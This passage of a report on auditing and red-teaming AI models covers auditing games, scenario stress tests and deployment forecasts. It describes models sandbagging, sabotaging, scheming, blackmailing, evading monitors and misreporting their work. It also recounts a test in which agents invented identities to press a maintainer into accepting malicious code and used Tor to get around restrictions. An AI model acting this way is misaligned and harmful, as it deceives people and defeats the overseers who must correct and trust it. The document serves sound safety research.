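Noisy evidence also distracted the agents. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have, which the agents then investigated. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own, and half of these agents used those questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involved. Petri did help agents find one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong. They found it in 41 of 64 investigations with Petri and 17 of 64 without it.

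Even good evidence did not always lead the agents to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the known tests. Sparse autoencoders picked out features related to the format of programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the summaries described a model growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agents reported sycophancy. A clue is much easier to recognise when the behaviour is already known, so a test that shows a tool's output to a judge who knows the answer will overrate the tool.

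Results also varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, and in 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger training. In the second group, which was the hardest, nine of the 12 tools added to chat lowered the agent's success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

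### Games that include harmless models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a game on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in tests. A model that hides an ability could pass a safety test it should fail. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the red team prepared five models. Two scored below their true ability on some tests. The other three were harmless, though two of them had odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning.

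The blue team of three or four people had to say which of the five models were underperforming. In the first phase they had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internals. They classified one model correctly. They gave each of the three harmless models more than a 90% chance of underperforming, and wrote that they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two underperformers. The rules rewarded high confidence, so the stated probabilities may be exaggerated, but tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

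One of the harmless models was effectively the blue team's small trusted comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team still found its behaviour suspicious, for example when it repeated commands that had already failed. They had expected a more capable model and mistook ordinary incompetence for deceit. People who know that some of the models they are examining are harmful are more likely to treat harmless oddities as evidence.

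The blue team based most of its predictions on reading transcripts and varying the prompts, and these methods largely misled it. Probes did better. They are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for a particular pattern, in this case one associated with deception. The probes gave consistently high readings on Cedar across many tests, but they also reacted to harmless behaviour in other models, and the blue team did not trust them enough to act on the result.

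In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct worked example restored its full performance, and the team confidently identified it as an underperformer. They also became less suspicious of one harmless model, but they no longer correctly identified the other underperformer and finished with two correct verdicts out of five. They ran out of time to try the same training on the test where that model was holding back. Later analysis showed that it would have raised the model's score there by about 35 percentage points, probably enough to convince them.

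Training on one worked example restored full performance in both underperforming models, but it also improved some harmless ones, in one case by ten points on difficult science questions. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* distinguishes removing underperformance from detecting it. A tester who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to identify the cause of a low score. Detection still matters because a model that underperforms on purpose may be deceptive in other ways. The training also needs a task with a clear correct answer, which many realistic tasks lack.

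Taylor and colleagues caution that one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate detection rates. In the practice game, where the models were simpler and the red team made little effort to fool anyone, the blue team caught one of the two underperforming models and accused none of the harmless ones. The red team's effort evidently matters as much as the detection method.

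A later game at Anthropic had the opposite outcome. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or damaging code, and added two harmless ones. Unlike the models in the other games, the saboteurs were not trained to evade an audit. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and a researcher who does the same job in real audits had two hours to reach a verdict. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

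Working alone, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, and the summaries of individual transcripts nearly always mentioned it. But the overall report omitted those cases, and the average scores did not reveal them because all five models, including the harmless ones, misbehaved in scattered and erratic ways. The researcher found the evidence by opening the highest-scoring transcripts. Averages are a poor way to look for rare behaviour, and anyone who reads only an automated audit's overall report may miss evidence recorded in its transcripts.

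This game shows that the audit works in an easy case. Correctly clearing two harmless models is also weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since an auditor who wrongly flags 78% of harmless models would still clear both about one time in 20.

### What each kind of access adds

| Access | Results |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | AuditBench: 35.5% with chat, 58.0% with the best tool. Underperformance game: transcripts and prompts mostly misled the blue team. Saboteur game: all five models classified correctly, with a person reading transcripts. |
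| Training data | Hidden-objective game: all three teams with it won, and the one without it lost. |
| Model internals | Hidden-objective game: the fastest team found the key data in 90 minutes. AuditBench: a gain on the easiest models and a loss on those with stronger training against confession. Underperformance game: a correct signal on one model, with false alarms on others. |
| Permission to train the model | Underperformance game: one example restored full performance in both underperforming models, and raised some harmless models' scores. |

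The games used different models, behaviours and investigators, so the rows are not a ranking. Investigators can identify a behaviour from outputs alone when it is overt or when varied prompts bring it out. Outputs are least reliable when the behaviour looks like an ordinary mistake, as underperformance does. Treutlein and colleagues expect the same difficulty with sabotage that consists only of slightly poor work, since no single transcript would prove it.

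AuditBench is the only one of these experiments large enough to show much about the value of access to a model's internals, and its results are mixed. On models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. They could still help a lot in particular cases. The agent recognised one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 investigations with chat alone and in eight with sparse autoencoders. But two of the output tools that had a helper reached 15, so access to the internals was not essential even there.

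The AI Security Institute notes that the methods that showed promise in its game need deeper access than external evaluators often get. The developer is therefore best placed to find a hidden behaviour, but also has the most to lose from announcing it. Access to training may become even more valuable. Researchers have trained models to report behaviours that they picked up during fine-tuning, and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists this among its April 2026 results, with the claim that the technique also works on models fine-tuned in very different ways.

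### Whether planted behaviours are a fair test

The objection that planted behaviours are not a fair stand-in for natural ones applies in both directions.

Planting a behaviour may make it easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that narrow fine-tuning leaves a conspicuous trace, which could make their models easier to audit than models in which a behaviour emerged more diffusely. Some of the techniques may also work only because the behaviour was planted. When the model that praised Anthropic's staff was asked to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training data had been full of such users. That clue let the agent find the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations. A behaviour that didn't come from such training data might leave no comparable clue. Investigators also usually know that there is something to find,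 whereas nobody knows this about a new model.

A planted behaviour may be harder to find than one that emerges by itself, because a red team can design it to be. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about when to do it. A model that developed the habit by itself would probably have to work out when and how to underperform, and might do so in written reasoning that a monitor could read. But Taylor and colleagues say such a model could also adapt to attempts to draw out its real ability, which theirs could not. Most emergent behaviour involves no attempt at concealment. For example, the model that recommended robbing a bank did so in answer to a simple question.

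Researchers have mainly responded by varying how they plant the behaviour, as AuditBench does. The objection still stands, but the results show how much the planting method matters. Average success ranged from 22% to 51% for the same 14 behaviours in the same base model. No sensitivity figure from these games can be applied to a real model. Comparisons between tools are more reliable when they hold across all planting methods, but few did. Failures are more informative than successes, because if a method misses a behaviour that is certainly present while a team is actively looking for it, there is little reason to trust the method when it finds nothing in a new model.

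Another reply is to use behaviours that no experimenter planted. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) applies such methods to Chinese models whose developers had censored them for their own reasons. This is more realistic, although the developers still added the censorship on purpose. Anthropic also reports that, outside the games, its automated red-teaming agent found behaviours in Claude Opus 4 before release that nobody had planted. Without a known right answer, though, nobody can tell how many others the agent missed.

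Some AuditBench models had a behaviour that nobody had deliberately planted. They sometimes finished an answer and then wrote an imaginary reply from the user. Sheshadri and colleagues discovered this only in a later quality check, when they scanned 11,060 transcripts for anything they had not planted. They then counted more closely and found it in about a fifth of a sample. A mistake in the data for the stronger training against confession had caused it. An agent that reported the fault would have earned no credit, because only the planted behaviour counted as a correct answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments.

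## Red-teaming and stress tests before release

Before releasing a new model, a company tries to provoke faults through red-teaming and stress tests. Unlike investigators in a blind auditing game, who know that someone may have planted a fault, the company doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

The term "red team" comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the practice from that game through Cold War simulations to computer security in the 1980s. They note that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew of red-teaming unless they had worked in the military or computer security.

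### A red-team exercise, step by step

A red-teaming exercise starts with a threat model, which describes who or what might cause which harm, and how. CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre that held a workshop on AI testing, points out that this description is a prediction about the AI model's effects on the world. The threat model determines who joins the team, which scenarios they try and what the company does with the results, so a mistake in it affects the whole exercise. It is the weakest step in testing for emergent behaviour, because no threat model lists such behaviour.

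The organisers then decide what access the testers get. Testing the finished product, with its filters on, shows what a customer would see, while testing with the filters off shows what the underlying model can do. If the purpose is to measure the filters, CSET suggests comparing the two versions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) usually wants to know the most a model can do, so in tests of hacking skill it has switched the filters off and given the model access to the open internet.

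The search combines people and programs. A person writes a prompt, reads the answer and adjusts the next prompt. A program can try far more variations. In the AuditBench experiments, a helper model that wrote up to 100 prompts at a time found much more than an agent writing its own prompts. Human teams have predictable gaps. Majumdar and colleagues cite research showing that most testing is in English and that most company red-teamers know little about law, ethics or other cultures.

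Scorers need a rule for what counts as a failure. They also need a record of what the model did, such as the commands it ran and the data it sent, because the model's own account is poor evidence. AISI now checks its hacking tests for cheating, which it defines as taking an action outside the scope of the task. Every model it checked attempted to cheat. The models did not reliably disclose this when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Cheating can also inflate a capability score, because the model appears to have solved a problem that it bypassed.

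The last steps are repair and retest. Majumdar and colleagues want teams to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix has not caused a new problem. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported results from such a cycle for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, which did something harmful and got it past a monitor in 32% of 400 simulated tasks. They then fine-tuned the model against its three worst tendencies, which were protecting itself, favouring AI over people and flattering users. The rate fell to 25%, while the model's average on five general tests fell only from 86.2 to 85.7. Fine-tuning against all five measured tendencies also gave 25%, but lowered the average to 83.5.

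They also tried telling the monitor which kinds of evasion this model was most prone to. That alone reduced failures from 32% to 30%, which could be due to chance. With both changes, the model still failed 22% of the tasks.

### Scenario stress tests

A red-teamer keeps changing the approach until the model fails, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of how often the fault occurs. In a scenario stress test, the designers set up a situation in advance that gives the model a reason and an opportunity to misbehave, then run it many times on several models and count the failures.

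In a well-known set of scenarios from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models goals that conflicted with the strategy of the company using them. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, Claude Opus 4 could resort to blackmail and corporate espionage even after acknowledging that these were unethical. This acknowledgement rules out the simplest explanation, that the model did not recognise the conduct as wrong, so just teaching it the rules would be unlikely to fix the behaviour.

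Huang and colleagues built a larger set, which they ran on 13 models from eight developers. It covers four kinds of danger, with five scenarios for each and 20 versions of every scenario, which makes 400 cases. The 20 versions differ only in surface details. One published example of each kind gives an idea of the design:

- In "autonomous misevolution", a model prepares to retrain a copy of itself on harmful data and presents the work as routine engineering.
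- In "malicious competition", a model short of memory on a shared computer shuts down another agent's process to free some.
- In "covert scheming", a model analysing malicious software keeps a hidden copy that it was supposed to destroy, and leaves this out of its report.
- In "cooperative subversion", a model without access to a database persuades another agent to lend it the credentials.

GPT-4.1 acted as the monitor and read each completed record. A case counted as a failure only if the model completed the harmful act and the monitor missed it. For Qwen3.5-27B, the failure rate was 48% in malicious competition and 22% in cooperative subversion.

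Critics usually object that such scenarios are contrived, and the published examples give them some support. In the covert-scheming case, the standing instructions tell the model to store the dangerous code in a hidden place before deleting the original. Following that bad instruction is a fault, but a different one from forming a secret plan. In the retraining case, the instructions cast the model as the supreme authority over the future of intelligence, so a failure might come from playing that role. The rates also depend on how hard the designers push the model, so the 48% figure applies to the model in that scenario and can't be used to estimate how often it would fail in ordinary use.

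Huang and colleagues reply that nobody can safely wait to observe a real loss of control, so simulation is the only way to study it beforehand. They agree that more realistic simulations are needed. Another reply is that this kind of pressure does occur by accident, as it did in one of AISI's own tests in July 2026.

### What AISI's agents did in July 2026

The test was meant to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In 122 runs, AISI had agents built on seven models try to break in and retrieve a piece of protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run.

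In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence that the agent's actions caused real-world harm. AISI acknowledged, however, that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

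Nobody told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI says they did so because they kept looking for ways to finish a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means, so AISI unintentionally set up a stress test. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

The rules were also incomplete. OpenAI notes that the instructions for the same test listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI had thought such instructions unnecessary for models with alignment training, and had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. The software developer Simon Willison held the institute responsible, writing that it had "accidentally attacked other companies" in a test with the safety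 filters off. That is a fair description of who created the conditions, but it doesn't explain why a model asked to break into a simulated network would invent people to deceive a stranger.

AISI detected this behaviour partly by luck. It began on 25 July, but the test's scoring did not check for it. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. An agent that had not needed Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI is now adding live monitoring of tests, as well as checks that each task can be solved as intended.

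### Opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

In September AISI ran a simulation in which agents could attempt the same kind of attack without reaching real people. AISI (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which insert malicious code into software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's filters against hacking misuse switched off.

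OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a commentary by the security company Socket, reports that Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, or about one per 1,600 tasks for Astra and one per 740 for Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports fewer harmful actions by Astra in tests of web browsing and office work.

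Both results can be right. Office coding tasks rarely give a model a reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI's simulation was designed around that possibility. A model can behave better on average but worse in one demanding situation. OpenAI's data gave a hint of this, as Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for credentials. OpenAI also warns that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show. A company with only the Codex result would have concluded that the new model was safer in every respect that mattered.

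### What positive and negative results prove

According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. Such proof is very valuable for early warning, because a single clear case is enough to show that a model can do something nobody intended. From the July test, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI learned of a behaviour that none of them had listed in advance.

A positive result does not establish how often a behaviour occurs. Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in nine of its 43 runs (21%), but the runs were not independent, because some agents found and used what earlier ones had left on the internet. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. A positive result also may not reveal the motive. AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed the situation was fictional. This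 matters for predicting what the model will do elsewhere, although a maintainer who accepted the code would have been affected either way.

Negative results are much weaker evidence. The other five models in the July test made a total of 44 runs without an unsanctioned action on the internet. If the runs were independent, that rules out a combined rate above about 7%. If the runs were split equally, each model made about nine, and a model that misbehaves in 28% of runs would still have a 5% chance of showing no misbehaviour in nine. The result also covers only those two ranges and that set of tools. CSET recommends treating any red-team result as a snapshot under specific conditions, since the model, its safeguards and the team all change.

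Companies often reverse this. A promise to "red-team this model for safety" is a promise to test it, but CSET observes that people hear an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards. If the team finds a fault and the company repairs it, the evidence that the repair worked is that tests no longer find the fault, which has the same limits as any other negative result.

### Predicting loss of control from smaller tests

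Long agent scenarios take a lot of resources to build and run, so it would be useful to predict their results from tests that need fewer. Huang and colleagues attempted this for loss of control, which they define as an AI system operating outside effective human or automated control, when regaining control is very difficult or impossible. They borrowed the idea from criminology that harmful conduct requires a motive, the ability to carry it out and weak control. They divide these three factors into 13 aspects and measure them with 29 tasks.

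| Factor | Aspects | One of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, pro-AI bias, sycophancy | Find dilemmas the model always answers the same way, attach a threat to its survival to that answer, and count how often it switches |
| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, hacking, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Repair real faults in software |
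| Monitoring evasion | Situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage | Ask the same questions in a supposed test and in supposed real use, and measure how much worse the model does in the test |

Each task gives a score from 0 to 1, where higher means riskier. The researchers average the tasks within each aspect, then the aspects within each factor, and multiply the three results:

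loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

Multiplying the three scores assumes that all three factors have to be present. With invented scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4, the result is 0.11. If the evasion score falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the result falls to 0.03, even if the other two scores stay the same. Multiplying fractions also produces small numbers, so the 13 models' results of 0.06 to 0.17 are less reassuring than they look. A model that scored 0.55 on every factor would get 0.17.

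Across the 13 models, the score had a correlation of 0.84 with the average failure rate in the 400 scenario cases, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Because there are only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.54 to 0.95 by the usual formula. Five of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so the 13 observations are not independent.

The researchers then tried to predict which scenarios would have high failure rates. Each scenario combines one aspect from each of three factors, so they multiplied only those three scores. The correlations were lower: 0.51 for misevolution, 0.55 for competition, 0.62 for scheming and 0.64 for cooperative subversion. Over all models and scenarios together, the correlation was 0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation in failure rates. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because twenty cases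 give only a rough estimate of a failure rate. A true rate of 30% would often be measured as anywhere from 10% to 50%.

The small tests did not use the scenario results, so the correlation is evidence that small tests can indicate which models need more extensive testing. But the same team designed both, and built the scenarios out of the aspects it had measured. If a model deceives a monitor in a short test and again in a longer one, it has behaved consistently. That is useful to know, but it falls short of a forecast of events outside the laboratory. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the score only in contained simulations. They also leave open how the three factors interact, beyond assuming that risk requires all three.

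The breakdown may be more useful than the total. Models were good at recognising their situation, including whether they were being monitored (average score 0.71), but were much less inclined to act on it (0.18 for sandbagging and 0.21 for sabotage). Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised monitoring well but seldom acted against it, while Gemini 3 Pro acted against it more readily. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally capable, but GPT-5.2 failed less often in the scenarios, a difference that a test of capability alone would have missed. Switching on extended reasoning in the Qwen models raised their misaligned-motive scores by 18% to 33%, so developers have reason to repeat the tests whenever they change how a model reasons.

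Researchers had already worried about all 13 aspects. The score can give early warning that a familiar danger is growing, but a new kind of behaviour would affect it only by chance. Developers have also released newer models since Huang and colleagues chose their models. OpenAI, for example, has gone from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, and nobody knows whether the relationship holds for the newer ones.

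### What happens when agents meet

AISI ran its July agents separately. One left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these. A tester who read only one run would have seen an agent posting a strange message or using something it had found, and would have had to compare several runs to see the collaboration.

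Single-agent tests miss this for two reasons. First, they leave out the messages that agents in a shared workspace receive from each other, which no tester wrote. Second, the number of possible contacts grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 1,000 form almost half a million. A behaviour that is rare in any one agent can then spread, because only one agent has to discover it before others can copy it. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had also been in contact.

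Some multi-agent tests exist. Half of Huang and colleagues' scenario cases involve other agents, with 100 competitive cases and 100 cooperative ones. They also measure persuasion by having one model try to talk another into accepting a falsehood or dropping a refusal. These tests help researchers study how one agent treats another, but the published examples involve very small groups and cannot show what hundreds of agents would do over several days.

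Larger tests are mostly at the planning stage. In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for adversarial testing of multiple agents working together. They describe practices for multi-agent systems as less mature than those for single agents. Until such tests exist, the easiest improvement may be to search the records of all runs together for shared accounts, files and messages, instead of scoring each run alone.

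### Testing the model and missing the system

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming began as a way of questioning a whole plan, but that AI companies have reduced it to looking for flaws in a finished model. They would start before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue through design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. During design, for example, the team would ask how users might come to rely too much on the system and whether anyone could monitor it properly.

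CSET makes a similar point about connected software. If an application passes data between a language model and a search engine, testing the model alone will not reveal faults in how the two interact. The July incident fits this criticism, since its causes included the model, a badly written task, an open internet connection and monitoring designed for another purpose.

The case for testing the model first is mainly practical. Testers have limited time, and a developer can test its own model but cannot reproduce every product that customers will build with it. A flaw in the model also reaches all those products at once. CSET suggests adding a staged release, similar to a software beta test, so that the red team can learn how people actually use the model.

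The lack of a common method is harder to defend. Participants in CSET's workshop agreed that there are no established best practices, and people use "red-teaming" both for attempts to break a model and for measurements of what it can do. If companies don't publish their methods, nobody can compare how well they tested their models. They have reasons for secrecy, since the details may be commercially valuable or could help an attacker, and the practice is still new. CSET proposes that a standards body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology collect and publish good practice. Common tests would make results comparable, but they would tend to cover known faults, so companies would still have to set aside time for open-ended search.

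### Do companies promise to look for unknown risks?

Very few AI companies commit to looking for risks outside their existing lists, for instance through open-ended red-teaming. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies of 12 companies, which describe how each plans to manage catastrophic risks. It scored every policy from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, including a group on whether the company commits to finding unlisted risks.

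Nine of the 12 companies scored 0% on this, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Amazon and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, suggest that red-teaming may turn up new risks, and NVIDIA writes that it may test for "emerging risks", but none describes a process for doing so. Most policies cover two to four known dangers, such as hacking and weapons of mass destruction. An early version of OpenAI's policy went further by including a team effort to identify new categories of risk and acknowledging that its list was almost certainly incomplete.

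The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues describe their standard as aspirational, so the low scores are partly a result of comparing a young industry with much older ones. They also assessed only what the policies promise. A company may do more or less than it has written down, and a promise earns credit even if the process behind it is poor. The assessors work for SaferAI, an organisation that helped to write G42's policy, though they published their reasoning for every score so that others can check it.

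There is some evidence that Anthropic does more than its documents commit it to. Stelling and colleagues note that it described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, and its automated agent found unplanted behaviours in Claude Opus 4. A company that scores 0% may therefore still be looking for unexpected behaviour, but outsiders have no commitment to hold it to. Open-ended search is also easy to cut when a release is late, because nobody can say beforehand what it would have found.

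## Forecasts checked against what models did after release

A red-team result shows that a model can misbehave, but rarely shows how often it will do so with ordinary users. A company that forecasts this rate before release can check the forecast against the rate it measures afterwards. OpenAI has done this for its GPT-5 models with a method it calls deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the forecasts with real use, drawing on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

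### How the simulation works

The new model takes over conversations that people have already had with the old one:

1. Sample recent conversations at random. Cut each one off just after a message from the user, which removes the old model's reply and everything that followed.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.
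4. Add any discoveries to the list of known misbehaviours and freeze the grader's instructions for each. The grader is an AI model that decides whether a reply shows the behaviour, and the share of replies it marks is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader with the same instructions on real conversations and compare the two rates.

Because the conversations are a random sample of real use, their failure rate estimates the rate in real use, unlike the failure rate on prompts chosen for their difficulty. The audit also only requires people to recognise a fault when it appears, not to guess which situation will bring it out. Freezing the grader prevents developers from adjusting it later to make their forecasts look better.

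The main test covered 20 categories of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking. Eleven were unsafe or disallowed responses, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing tool results or claiming to be working in the background. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### Three predictions about GPT-5.4

The researchers preregistered three hypotheses, meaning that they filed them in a public registry, along with the statistical tests, before seeing the results:

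- The simulation forecasts rates better than simply assuming that each rate stays the same as for the previous model.
- It also forecasts better than Challenging Prompts, a set of past user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used this set in launch decisions, and it covers nine of the 20 categories.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 1 in 35,000 or more.

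For the first two, they scored each forecast rate p against the K bad replies found among N real ones:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] ÷ N

A lower score is better. On average, the score is lowest when the forecast equals the true rate, and it is especially high when the forecast is near zero for something that happens fairly often.

The first hypothesis failed. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than that of the no-change assumption (p = 0.66). In other words, a method with no advantage would do at least this well about two times in three. The published rates show why. All are per 100,000 replies:

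| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which the no-change assumption missed. But it forecast that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose. That error and the one for calculator hacking outweighed its gains in other categories. The simulation would come out ahead if fabricated facts were excluded, but excluding calculator hacking instead would still leave the no-change assumption narrowly ahead. Because the result depends so heavily on one category, it can't show which method is better.

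Williams and colleagues offer two explanations. Many rates barely moved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the simulation has a fixed bias that matters most when little has changed. The bias is visible for harassment, where the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4.

The simulation had a smaller error than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. The result for the 11 categories overstates the simulation's advantage, because assuming no change is bound to do badly when changes are large. A developer also can't know which rates changed that much until after release.

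Over all three forecast releases, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. Almost any sensible forecast will correlate well with the real rates, because some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change assumption.

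The researchers first filed forecasts for the second hypothesis on 6 March 2026, before release. After release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real outcomes. They call the new forecasts outcome-blinded because they did not make them entirely before release. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes, both of which had made the simulation look better. A programming error had weakened the Challenging Prompts estimates, and someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

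| Forecasts | p-value against no change | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised, outcomes still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The final figure of 0.047 falls just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation, because they made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts filed before release had no clear advantage over either alternative. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing all three rows, since the middle one alone would have looked like a success.

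The third hypothesis held, as an audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The study did not measure the audit's sensitivity. Its threshold of 1 in 35,000 assumes that the audit finds any behaviour that appears at least ten times. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average in a sample this size, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With up to ten new behaviours, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%. The rule of three would give a much lower bound, about 1 in 230,000, but only if the audit could recognise a new behaviour from a single case.

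### What the 92% figure covers

In the study's best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported both figures but omitted the failed comparison with unchanged rates.

The percentages stand for 12 out of 13 cases and 7 out of 13. Challenging Prompts covers nine categories, so three changes of model give 27 cases. The 13 are those in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Over all 27, the simulation got 20 right and Challenging Prompts got 16. For GPT-5.4, the only model with blinded forecasts, each method got seven of nine right.

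The two methods disagreed on only five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of these concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the Challenging Prompts, so the prompts gave no basis for predicting a change. The researchers counted each of these ties as a wrong answer. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the prompts in seven.

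The extremism cases still show a weakness of fixed test sets. A set on which every model scores zero can't show that one model is worse than another, but in real use there were about 0.8 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 4.6 for GPT-5.4. The simulation also correctly predicted the direction of 84% of large changes across all 20 categories, including those for which OpenAI had no Challenging Prompts. For emergent behaviour, that coverage may matter more than a few points of accuracy, because a new behaviour never has a ready-made test set.

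### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns something that training happens to reward instead of what its developers wanted. The model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1 and was that model's most frequent misaligned behaviour. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic over the whole period.

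In a later simulation of GPT-5.1's release, the automated audit found the behaviour. Nobody had to write a test for it, and the original conversations did not need to contain it, because ordinary requests were enough to bring it out. This is the best evidence so far that a deployment simulation can give early warning of an emergent behaviour, but it comes from a retrospective study of a single, fairly common behaviour that OpenAI already knew about.

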